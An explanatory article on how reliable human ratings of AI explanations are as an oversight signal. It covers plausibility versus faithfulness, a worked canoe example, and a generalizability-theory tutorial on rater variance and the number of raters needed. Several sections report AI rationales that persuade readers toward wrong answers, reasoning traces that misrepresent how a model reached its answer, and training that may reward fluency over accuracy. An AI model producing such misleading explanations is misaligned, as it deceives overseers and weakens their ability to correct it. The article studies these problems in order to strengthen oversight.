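# How reliable are human judgments of AI explanations as an oversight signal?

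## What people judge when they rate an AI explanation

An AI explanation is text in which an AI system gives reasons for an answer or action. Some systems write it before the answer, as a reasoning trace, and some write it afterwards, as a rationale. Developers and auditors ask people, called raters, to score or compare these explanations. They use the raters' judgments as an oversight signal, which means that the judgments help to correct the system, either as training feedback or as evidence in an audit. The signal's value depends on what the raters were responding to, which can be hard to determine.

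Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a question about whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a floating canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. The level goes down. In the canoe, the rock displaces its own weight in water, but on the bottom of the pool it displaces only its own volume, which is less water because rock is denser than water. In a trial run with 90 undergraduates, 19% got this right.

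Imagine now that an AI system answers "up" and adds a rationale (the wording is invented):

> While the rock is in the canoe, it isn't touching the water, so it takes up no room in the pool. Once it is under water, it pushes aside its own volume of water, which raises the level. The canoe will float a little higher without the rock, but it is still in the pool, so this doesn't change the level.

Most of this is true, but the end is wrong. A canoe that floats higher displaces less water, and that reduction is larger than what the rock adds. A reader in a hurry would very likely miss the mistake. Jones and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's own answers to questions like this one, and the people could reply. On the last question of a session, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 78% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

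### Four properties of one text

Someone who scores the canoe rationale could be judging at least four things: its plausibility, the correctness of its reasoning, its faithfulness, or its usefulness to the reader.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Most of those undergraduates would probably rate the canoe rationale high and a physics teacher would rate it low, so the score depends partly on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader while a doctor spots the flaw. Explanations can also make a wrong answer look right, which *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) calls "adversarial helpfulness". In the experiments of *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), AI rationales in favour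 of an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers and lowered their ratings of right ones, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it sound doubtful.

Reasoning is correct if its steps are true and lead to the conclusion. The canoe rationale fails at one identifiable point. Even a right answer would not have shown that the reasoning was correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three AI models had written to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step.

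Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. If the model did treat the floating canoe as making no difference, its rationale is faithful, even though it is wrong. The same rationale, word for word, would be unfaithful if the model gave its answer only because the user had typed "I think it goes up".

Usefulness is how much the explanation helps readers do what they need to do, which is often to decide whether to accept the answer. The rationale is quite useful to a reader who checks the sentence about the canoe, because the error is visible there, but it may leave a reader who doesn't check worse off than the answer "up" alone would.

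### Why reading cannot establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness and warn researchers not to confuse them. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reasons convincing, and assumes they describe how the model works. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully they read it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

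This argument is a little too strong, because reading alone can sometimes expose an unfaithful explanation. A trace that argues for "down" and ends in "up" cannot fully explain how the model reached its answer. But a consistent explanation is not necessarily faithful. The canoe rationale contains no contradiction, and it would contain none whether the model had reasoned that way or had merely agreed with the user.

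Raters do not seem to notice when an explanation was written without information about how the AI reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had given to hard entrance-exam problems. One group also saw R1's own reasoning trace. Another saw a rationale by a different model, which had received only the question and R1's answer and so had no information about how R1 reached it. People said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases with the trace and 83% with the rationale. R1's traces are long and may not be faithful themselves, so the study did not necessarily compare a true account with a false one.

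Labeling a rating "faithfulness" does little to ensure that it measures whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had raters score faithfulness with two items, one on gaps in the reasoning and one on whether the reasoning agreed with the facts supplied. Both items concern correctness. R1's traces scored about 3.3 out of 5 on each. Texts that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts scored 4.7 and 4.8, although no model had used them to reach an answer.

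Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires some access to the model beyond the one text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a maths solution in which the model's estimated probability for its final answer had passed 0.8 by step 2, but the text did not state that answer until step 6, so to a reader the model appeared to be still working. Readers are also bad at guessing which parts of a trace mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that when people were given four sentences and asked which had influenced a later one, they chose correctly 29% of the time.

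A stronger check is to change something inside the model and watch the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) take as their standard an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appeared to use an internal representation of Texas to reach "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld insist on this kind of check even for tools that translate a model's internal states into English, because those translations can also read well and be wrong. Most measures of faithfulness are less direct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so two of them may give conflicting results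 for the same model.

People can still take part in such work if they have more information than the text alone provides. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one method, which is to test whether readers can predict the model's behaviour from its explanation. A reader of the canoe rationale would expect the same model to answer "up" when asked about an anchor thrown from a rowing boat into a pond. If the model answers "down", the rationale was a poor guide to how it handles such questions.

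An explanation can help people even if it is wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different decisions. A reader deciding whether to accept a single answer needs an argument to check, and it hardly matters whether the model used that argument to reach the answer. It matters a great deal if the reader is deciding whether to trust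 the model on the next hundred questions.

### Ratings in training and in audits

Training mostly relies on preference comparisons. A rater sees two candidate answers to the same question, explanations included, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters will prefer. It assigns each answer a number r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

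1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. The developer then trains the original model to write answers with high predicted ratings. No person reads most of those answers. If the raters were responding to plausibility, the training favours plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats as an ethical issue in its own right. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training is why AI rationales are so persuasive, though they did not test this.

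The formula uses only the difference between the two numbers, so a rater's harshness toward both candidates cancels out. A preference for long answers still affects the result, since one of the two is usually longer.

An audit compares a system with a fixed standard, such as an average of at least 4 out of 5 for correctness of reasoning. Suppose one rater gives two explanations a 5 and a 4, and another gives the same two a 4 and a 3. The raters agree about which explanation is better and would supply identical training data, but the system passes with the first rater and fails with the second. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that mark essays, makes the same point about education, where ranking essays in the same order is not enough if a score decides a placement or a pass.

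### Reliability, validity and three kinds of trouble

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other raters, items or occasions, and it depends heavily on the question asked. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on which step was the first false one. The form also asked about coherence, and 92% of those judgments were the same. A question that gets the same answer for nearly every text cannot be used to tell good explanations from bad ones, and the researchers dropped it.

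Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A rating can be highly reliable without being valid. In the canoe example, if students judged the answer by their own understanding of physics, a single student would be right 19% of the time, a majority of three voting independently about 9%, and a majority of eleven about 1%. Adding raters makes the verdict more consistent but also more likely to be wrong because of shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same direction.

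Rater variance is the variation in scores that comes from who did the scoring. Some of it is severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower than others do. *Rating the Raters* (2026) illustrates this with hate speech labeling, where severe raters have a higher threshold for applying the label. The rest comes from raters reacting differently to particular texts. A pilot can estimate how much each source contributes.

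Halo occurs when one impression of a text affects its scores on separate criteria. A rater who likes the brisk opening of the canoe rationale may give it 5 for clarity and then, without much thought, 5 for correctness and 5 for faithfulness. Uniform scores do not prove halo, however. The R1 traces in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues came last on every quality raters scored, but they may have been hard to read in every way.

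Fluency bias is the tendency to rate content higher because the text is smooth, long, confident or well formatted. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.46 between rating and word count. Some of this preference may be fair, since a longer explanation can contain more content, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of content from that of length.

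### The precedent of student marking

The nearest precedent for rating AI explanations is the marking of students' written answers. Examiners read free text, give credit for the working as well as the result, and have to produce marks that do not depend on who marked the script. Their marks are used both to rank candidates and to decide who passes. *LLM Judges as Raters* cites a century of research on human markers, which has found differences in severity, halo effects and drift from one occasion to the next, even among markers whose scores track quality equally well. Anyone designing a rating scheme for AI explanations can use the methods for measuring these faults largely unchanged.

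The comparison with examiners is imperfect, partly because raters of AI explanations often don't know the right answer, while examiners usually do. Even an official answer key may not help at the level of difficulty where oversight matters most. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for AI models, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

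Students also get little practice at pleasing a particular marker. A student may learn that an examiner likes long introductions, but has only a handful of marked essays a year to learn from. Training adjusts a model against many thousands of ratings, so even a slight preference that raters share can become a habit of the model. Research on markers estimates how large such preferences are from the work of people who write for a mark only now and then. Those estimates may well be too low for a model, which is under much more pressure to exploit the preferences.

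Marking exams has no close counterpart to faithfulness. An examiner marks a proof as written, even if the candidate copied the result from a neighbour and made up the working afterwards. Exam boards look for copying in other ways, such as comparing scripts from adjacent desks or questioning the candidate in person, and nobody expects the marker to detect it by reading one script more carefully.

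## Running a pilot to find where disagreement comes from

Before a rating scheme goes into use, its designer can run a pilot in which several raters score the same explanations. The scores will differ, partly because some explanations are better than others and partly because of who did the scoring. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation comes from each of several sources like these. Educational researchers developed it for problems like marking essays, and its formulas apply unchanged to AI explanations.

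Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which came later, uses analysis of variance to divide that error into separate amounts for separate sources. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, credits the defining account of the theory to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Shavelson and Webb published a short primer in 1991, and in the same year Shavelson's *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* explained the theory for tests of soldiers' job performance.

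In generalizability theory, a facet is a source of variation in the rating procedure, such as raters, questions or occasions. The things people score, here the explanations, are called the objects of measurement and don't count as a facet. A pilot that estimates how much each source contributes to the variation is a generalizability study, or G study. A decision study, or D study, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a planned rating scheme would be.

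### Whose scores count

Before collecting any data, the designer has to decide which raters would be acceptable. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a teaching text from 1992, describes an imaginary investigator who is planning a writing test and accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters. Another investigator might want high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the first investigator's results may be of little use to the second.

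The choice matters at least as much for AI explanations. An explanation's universe score is the average score it would get over all acceptable raters and conditions. For the canoe rationale, that average would depend on whether the acceptable raters are undergraduates or physics teachers. A pilot with undergraduates can't show how reliable the teachers' scores would be.

### The score model

Suppose that every rater scores every explanation, which makes the design crossed. The theory writes the score that rater r gives to explanation e as

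X(e,r) = μ + ν(e) + ν(r) + ν(e,r)

Here μ is the overall average, and ν(e) is the explanation's universe score minus μ. The term ν(r) is the rater's own average minus μ, so it is negative for a severe rater. The residual, ν(e,r), is whatever remains.

If the explanations and the raters are random samples from large populations, these effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(e) + σ²(r) + σ²(er)

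Each term on the right is a variance component. Brennan admits that the assumption of random sampling is seldom literally true but calls it a useful idealization. The scores must be numbers, but they don't have to follow a bell curve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, points out that averaging scores from 1 to 5 assumes equal steps between them. According to the chapter, this is usually defensible if the scale has at least five points and they are roughly evenly spaced.

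The residual mixes a rater's lasting reaction to a particular explanation with variation from one occasion to the next. A rater may give an explanation a low score because of a lasting dislike of it, perhaps due to a confusing analogy, or simply because they were tired. One score per rater and explanation isn't enough to distinguish these causes. A designer who wants to separate them would have to ask the same raters to score the same explanations again, preferably after they have forgotten their first scores.

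### A rating table worked by hand

In this invented pilot, three raters scored four explanations from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The calculation starts with mean squares, which measure how far the averages and the individual scores are spread out.

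- **Explanations.** Their means differ from the overall mean of 3 by 1, 0, 0 and −1. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the three raters gives 6, and dividing by one less than the number of explanations gives MS(e) = 2.
- **Raters.** Their means differ from 3 by 1, 0 and −1. The squares again add up to 2. Multiplying by the four explanations gives 8, and dividing by one less than the number of raters gives MS(r) = 4.
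- **Residual.** For each cell, take the score, subtract the row mean and the column mean, and add the overall mean. For explanation A and rater 1 this is 4 − 4 − 4 + 3 = −1. Six of the twelve cells come out at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0, so the squares add up to 6. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives MS(er) = 1.

MS(e) is too large to serve as the variance of the explanations, because the residual also pushes their means apart. Its expected value is σ²(er) + n_r σ²(e), where n_r is the number of raters. The expected value of MS(r) is σ²(er) + n_e σ²(r), where n_e is the number of explanations. Solving for the components gives

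σ²(er) = MS(er) = 1

σ²(e) = (MS(e) − MS(er)) / n_r = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

σ²(r) = (MS(r) − MS(er)) / n_e = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

In this table, the raters differ in severity more than the explanations differ in quality. But four explanations are far too few to rely on. Even if the explanations had been equally good and the scores varied only randomly around each rater's average, MS(e) would have been at least twice MS(er) about one time in five.

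Small pilots can also produce negative variance estimates, even though a variance cannot be negative. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, notes that analysts often set these estimates to zero and that a larger sample may remove the problem. The slides also show how to fit the model with `lmer`, a function in the statistical language R that is much more convenient once the table has hundreds of rows.

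### From components to coefficients

In practice, a scheme will usually average the scores of several raters. Averaging over n raters divides the severity component and the residual by n but doesn't change the explanation component. The amount of error then depends on what the scores are used for.

When people use the scores to compare explanations that the same raters scored, severity cancels out and only the residual counts. This is relative error:

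σ²(δ) = σ²(er) / n

When people hold each score against a fixed standard, severity counts too, and the result is absolute error:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(r) / n + σ²(er) / n

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is for comparisons, and the dependability coefficient is for fixed standards:

Eρ² = σ²(e) / (σ²(e) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(e) / (σ²(e) + σ²(Δ))

Eρ² and Φ both range from 0 to 1, and Φ is never larger than Eρ². For the averages in the small table, Eρ² is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.33) = 0.50 and Φ is 0.36.

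As a second invented example, with rounder numbers, suppose a much larger pilot gave variance components of 0.30 for explanations, 0.10 for rater severity and 0.60 for the residual. Single scores then have a variance of 1.

| Raters | Relative error | Absolute error | Coefficient for comparison | Coefficient for a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
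| 8 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

A designer who wants 0.80 therefore needs 8 raters for comparisons and 10 for a fixed standard, since 9 raters give a Φ of 0.79.

Coefficients become harder to raise as they approach 1. Brennan explains this with the ratio of universe score variance to error variance, which grows in proportion to the number of raters. In the example, each rater adds 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 to the ratio for comparisons. A coefficient of 0.80 corresponds to a ratio of 4, which requires 8 raters. A coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to a ratio of 9, which requires 18 raters, and 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19, which requires 38.

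A coefficient also depends on which explanations went into the pilot. Suppose the scheme will be used to choose among several answers from one model to the same question, and these answers are so alike that σ²(e) is 0.10 instead of 0.30. With the same errors as before, eight raters would then reach a coefficient of 0.57. If the designer had padded the pilot with gibberish, raising σ²(e) to 1.20, the same eight raters would have appeared to reach 0.94. The explanations in a pilot should resemble the ones raters will see later, and be as similar to one another as those will be.

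For this reason Brennan recommends reporting error variances next to the coefficients. The square root of the absolute error variance is the standard error of measurement, in points on the rating scale. With five raters it is √0.14, or about 0.37, so if an explanation's average rating is 3.8, it is quite uncertain whether its universe score is above or below 4.

Scores far from the pass mark are easier to classify, and one version of the dependability coefficient takes this into account by adding (μ − λ)² to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, where μ is the average score and λ is the pass mark. If the average score in the invented example is 3.2 and the pass mark is 4, the coefficient for five raters is (0.30 + 0.64) / (0.30 + 0.64 + 0.14) = 0.87, compared with 0.68 if the average score equals the pass mark. The coefficient is higher because fewer explanations are close enough to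 the pass mark for the error to matter, though the error itself is the same size. A designer who quotes the 0.87 should probably explain this.

### When each explanation has its own raters

Large rating projects rarely have everyone score everything. Often a few people score one explanation and a few others score the next, so raters are nested within explanations. An explanation may then get a low average only because its raters were harsh, so severity no longer cancels out in comparisons. According to NCME, relative error becomes as large as absolute error. In the invented example, five raters per explanation would reach 0.68 for comparisons instead of 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take 10 raters per explanation even if only comparisons mattered.

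The loss is small here because severity is only 0.10. In the table worked by hand, where severity was 0.75, using separate raters for each explanation would lower the coefficient for comparisons from 0.50 to 0.36.

A preference comparison avoids this problem because one person reads both candidates. The problem remains when different people score different candidates, even if a developer later converts those scores into preferences.

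The pilot itself should be crossed if at all possible. A crossed pilot gives separate components for severity and the residual, which a designer can add together to work out what a nested scheme would achieve. A nested pilot gives only their sum, 0.70, with no way to divide it into 0.10 and 0.60. Brennan also advises sampling many conditions of every facet, which here means many raters as well as many explanations. Even with 500 explanations, a pilot with two raters estimates severity from a single difference between two people.

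### Why agreement statistics show less

Many projects report percentage agreement instead, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects it for chance. If p_o is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of labels at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every item gets the same label. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, agreement on coherence was 92%. Two raters who each marked a random 96% of solutions "coherent" without reading them would agree just as often, and their kappa would be 0.

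Even with the correction, kappa doesn't distinguish a harsh rater from an erratic one. In the audit example, one rater scored two explanations 5 and 4, and the other scored them 4 and 3. The raters differ only in severity, but their kappa is −0.33 because they never give the same score. Similarly, no two raters in the table worked by hand gave any explanation the same score, although the averages had a coefficient of 0.50 for comparisons.

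Severity and residual disagreement also need different remedies. A designer can deal with differences in severity by having the same raters score everything being compared, or by adjusting their scores afterwards. Neither helps with a large residual, which calls for more raters or a clearer question. A single agreement figure doesn't show which remedy is needed, and it applies only to the rating scheme that produced it. A designer can't put percentage agreement or plain kappa into the formulas above to predict how reliable eight raters would be.

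Brennan describes a framework he developed with Michael Kane, in which kappa, Φ and the generalizability coefficient are variations on one calculation. The analyst chooses a rule for how much any two scores agree, finds the average agreement, subtracts what chance would produce, and divides by the highest value possible after the same subtraction. A rule that gives 1 for identical scores and 0 for all others produces kappa. A rule that multiplies the two scores' distances from a pass mark produces Φ. A rule that multiplies their distances from the average of the panel or rater they came from produces the generalizability coefficient.

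Plain kappa is a poor fit for a five-point scale mostly because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the distance between ratings into account. With quadratic weights, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, it estimates an intraclass correlation, which is the same kind of ratio of variances as the coefficients above. In the invented example, it would be close to 0.30, the value for one rater against a fixed standard, but it would not show how much of the error comes from severity and how much from the residual.

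Agreement statistics are the natural choice when the answers have no order, such as when raters pick the first false step in a solution. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, is practical here because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

### Adding questions as a facet

So far, the object of measurement has been a single explanation. An auditor is more likely to want to draw a conclusion about a system from how it explains its answers to a sample of questions. If several systems explain their answers to the same questions, and the same raters score all the explanations, the design crosses systems (s), questions (t, for tasks) and raters (r), and has seven variance components.

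The last column below comes from the writing test in Brennan's module, where the numbers are also made up. Here, systems replace the students and questions replace the essay prompts.

| Component | What it measures | Estimate from mean squares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(s) | Differences between systems, averaged over questions and raters | [MS(s) − MS(st) − MS(sr) + MS(str)] / (n_t n_r) | 0.25 |
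| σ²(t) | Some questions get higher scores than others | [MS(t) − MS(st) − MS(tr) + MS(str)] / (n_s n_r) | 0.06 |
| σ²(r) | Rater severity | [MS(r) − MS(sr) − MS(tr) + MS(str)] / (n_s n_t) | 0.02 |
| σ²(st) | The order of the systems changes from question to question | [MS(st) − MS(str)] / n_r | 0.15 |
| σ²(sr) | The order of the systems changes from rater to rater | [MS(sr) − MS(str)] / n_t | 0.04 |
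| σ²(tr) | Some raters are harsh on particular questions | [MS(tr) − MS(str)] / n_s | 0.00 |
| σ²(str) | Everything else | MS(str) | 0.12 |

Relative error now contains every component that could change the order of the systems, and each one shrinks with the number of questions, of raters or of both:

σ²(δ) = σ²(st) / n_t + σ²(sr) / n_r + σ²(str) / (n_t n_r)

Absolute error is relative error plus σ²(t) / n_t, σ²(r) / n_r and σ²(tr) / (n_t n_r). With three questions and two raters, relative error is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09 and absolute error is 0.12. The coefficients are 0.74 for comparing systems with each other and 0.68 for judging them against a fixed standard.

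The Spearman–Brown formula, an older rule for predicting how reliability grows as a test gets longer, overestimates reliability here. It predicts 0.85 for twice as many questions, while Brennan gets 0.82 from the components. The formula halves all of the error, but the part that comes from raters ordering the systems differently stays at 0.02 however many questions there are.

The same components show that raters can rank texts reliably without reliably ranking the systems that wrote them. Suppose each system explains one answer and two raters score the explanation. The variance between texts is σ²(s) + σ²(t) + σ²(st) = 0.46, and the raters' relative error is (0.04 + 0.00 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.08, so the coefficient for ranking texts is 0.85. The coefficient for ranking systems on one common question is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.06) = 0.52. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise it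 only to 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, because one question is a poor sample of what a system can explain.

### Fixed and hidden facets

The auditor could object that these three questions are the only ones of interest. Brennan describes an investigator who takes this view and would repeat the test with new raters but always the same prompts. Prompts are then a fixed facet, so their component drops out, and the 0.05 for changes of order between prompts moves from the error to the universe score. This raises the coefficient for comparisons from 0.74 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88.

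Treating the prompts as fixed narrows the investigator's claim without improving the ratings. The result doesn't show how the same people would do on other prompts. This choice can matter in practice. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025) analysed ratings of schoolchildren's texts on eight scales. Dependability was 0.89 if the scales were treated as a sample of possible scales and 0.95 if they were treated as the only ones. If an investigator fixes every facet, no error remains by definition, but Brennan remarks that no measurement procedure is that precise.

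A facet can also be fixed unintentionally. If all the raters in a pilot work on one afternoon, use one form and see each explanation in one wording, then occasion, form and wording are hidden facets. They affect the scores, but the pilot can't estimate their effects because it includes only one condition of each. NCME's slides call this "the problem of one", Brennan's term, and say that the resulting reliability figures will be biased.

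The figures are usually too high, for the same reason as with fixed prompts. Any effect that the single afternoon or the single form had on an explanation's relative standing gets counted as part of its universe score. The slides show the pattern with tests. Reliability from one sitting is almost always at least as high as reliability from two sittings with the same questions, which is almost always at least as high as reliability from two sittings with different questions.

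### A preference that all raters share

The most serious case for AI explanations is a preference that nearly every rater has. Return to the invented pilot with components of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Suppose that 0.18 of the 0.30 reflects how accurate the explanations are, and that the other 0.12 comes from a liking for fluent text that all raters share to the same degree. Suppose also that fluency has nothing to do with accuracy. The score model becomes

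X(e,r) = μ + a(e) + f(e) + ν(r) + ν(e,r)

where a(e) is the part due to accuracy and f(e) is the part due to fluency. Now average over all acceptable raters. The last two terms vanish, because they average out to zero, but f(e) is the same for every rater and stays. The average is μ + a(e) + f(e), and this average is the universe score by definition. The theory therefore counts the shared preference as signal.

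The same result follows from how the pilot estimates σ²(e). In a crossed design, that estimate equals the average covariance between pairs of raters, which measures how much their scores rise and fall together. In the table worked by hand, the three pairs have covariances of 0.33, 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33, the same figure obtained from the mean squares. Two raters' scores rise and fall together whether both respond to accuracy or both respond to fluency. A pilot in which all of the 0.30 came from accuracy would give the same three components, so the two situations can't be distinguished by analyzing the components.

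The correlation between the average of n raters and accuracy is

√(0.18 / (0.30 + 0.60 / n))

Increasing the number of raters from eight to a hundred raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.98, but raises the correlation with accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.77. More raters cannot push the correlation above √(0.18 / 0.30), or about 0.77, because their average rating would still measure a mix of accuracy and fluency.

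These figures hold only if fluency and accuracy are unrelated. They would be better if smoother explanations were usually more accurate, and worse if a system wrote most smoothly where it was wrong. The pilot doesn't show how the two are related either.

If raters like fluency to different degrees, their average liking still counts as universe score. Only their departures from that average go into the residual, where they appear in the pilot as disagreement. If all raters are half a point too generous to every explanation, the extra half point goes into μ and affects no variance component. This does not distort comparisons between explanations, but with a pass mark of 4 it lets through explanations that deserve 3.5, and the dependability coefficient does not change. Agreement statistics also fail to detect a bias that all raters share. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about AI models that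 act as judges, which can agree closely because they share a bias.

Kane's 1982 paper *A Sampling Model for Validity*, as Brennan summarizes it, uses the same tools to separate the observations a standardized procedure allows from the wider universe people want to draw conclusions about. Reliability concerns generalizing to the allowed observations, and validity concerns generalizing to the wider universe. If a pilot shows each explanation in only one wording, its results generalize to other raters reading that wording, but the designer presumably wants to know about the reasoning, however it is worded.

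If the preference for fluent text is a response to wording, then the 0.12 comes from a hidden facet. It counts as error when scores are generalized across wordings, and the coefficient for eight raters is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12 + 0.075) = 0.48 instead of 0.80. The square root of 0.48 is 0.69, the correlation with accuracy found above. A designer could estimate the variance due to wording separately by having raters score the same reasoning in several wordings.

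This won't reveal every shared error. The undergraduates who think the water in the pool rises will think so however the canoe rationale is worded and whenever they read it. As long as undergraduates are the only acceptable raters, their mistake is part of the universe score, and exposing it takes a physics teacher or an independently checked answer.

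## Deciding how many raters and how many explanations

Most of the variance components in the pilot examples above were invented. Real components from student marking differ so much between kinds of test that no single number of raters would suit them all. Raters caused a large share of the error when they graded college essays without criteria, and almost none when they scored school science tests with detailed criteria.

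### Essays graded without criteria

In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott reported that teachers' grades for high school essays and geometry answers varied widely. Brennan writes in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) that these studies gave considerable support to objective testing, and that untrained raters and the lack of agreed criteria undoubtedly contributed to the results.

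Half a century later, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine possible grades. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. The researchers gave them no common criteria, to see how people disagree when nobody controls the grading. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31.

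We can use that correlation to estimate roughly how many readers such a scheme needs. If 0.31 is the generalizability coefficient for one reader, each reader adds 0.31 / 0.69 ≈ 0.45 to the ratio of universe score variance to error variance. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, which takes nine readers.

Nine readers are enough only if they fairly represent all the acceptable readers. Diederich and colleagues grouped readers whose grades rose and fell together and found five "schools of thought". A pilot with readers from only one school would show a higher coefficient because they would agree better with one another, even though another school might rank the papers differently. Occupation did not predict a reader's school well. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field. A designer can look for such groups in a pilot,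 but only if the pilot has many raters.

Ratings of AI answers can be just as noisy. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored 288 answers to questions about diabetes cases, half written by a chatbot and half by clinicians. The reliability of the overall quality score was 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 raters, or 8 to 17 given the confidence interval. For the chatbot's answers alone, one rater's reliability was 0.15, which implies that about 22 raters would be needed to reach 0.80. This estimate is even less precise, but it is the relevant one for choosing among a chatbot's answers.

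### Science tests scored with detailed criteria

In 1989–90, California ran a voluntary statewide science assessment in which students moved through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified rocks, measured properties of water and investigated why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters scored every written response from 0 to 4, using criteria that teams of teachers had developed. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao published an analysis in 1993, and Brennan gives the variance components:

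| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Differences in general performance | 0.298 |
| Tasks | Some tasks are harder than others | 0.092 |
| Raters | Severity | 0.003 |
| Students × tasks | The order of the students changes from task to task | 0.493 |
| Students × raters | The order of the students changes from rater to rater | 0.000 |
| Tasks × raters | Some raters are harsh on particular tasks | 0.002 |
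| Residual | Everything else | 0.148 |

The raters' severity and their preferences for particular students or tasks add up to only 0.005, presumably because the criteria were clear and the raters were well trained. The largest component by far is students × tasks. A student who did well with the rocks might do badly with the lake water, and another student might do the reverse. Brennan reports that this component tends to be large in almost all published performance assessments.

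With five tasks and one rater, the coefficient for comparing students is 0.70. Using three raters raises it to 0.73, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.75, because they would all score the same five tasks. Using ten tasks and one rater raises it to 0.82 and takes 10 ratings per student, compared with 15 for five tasks and three raters.

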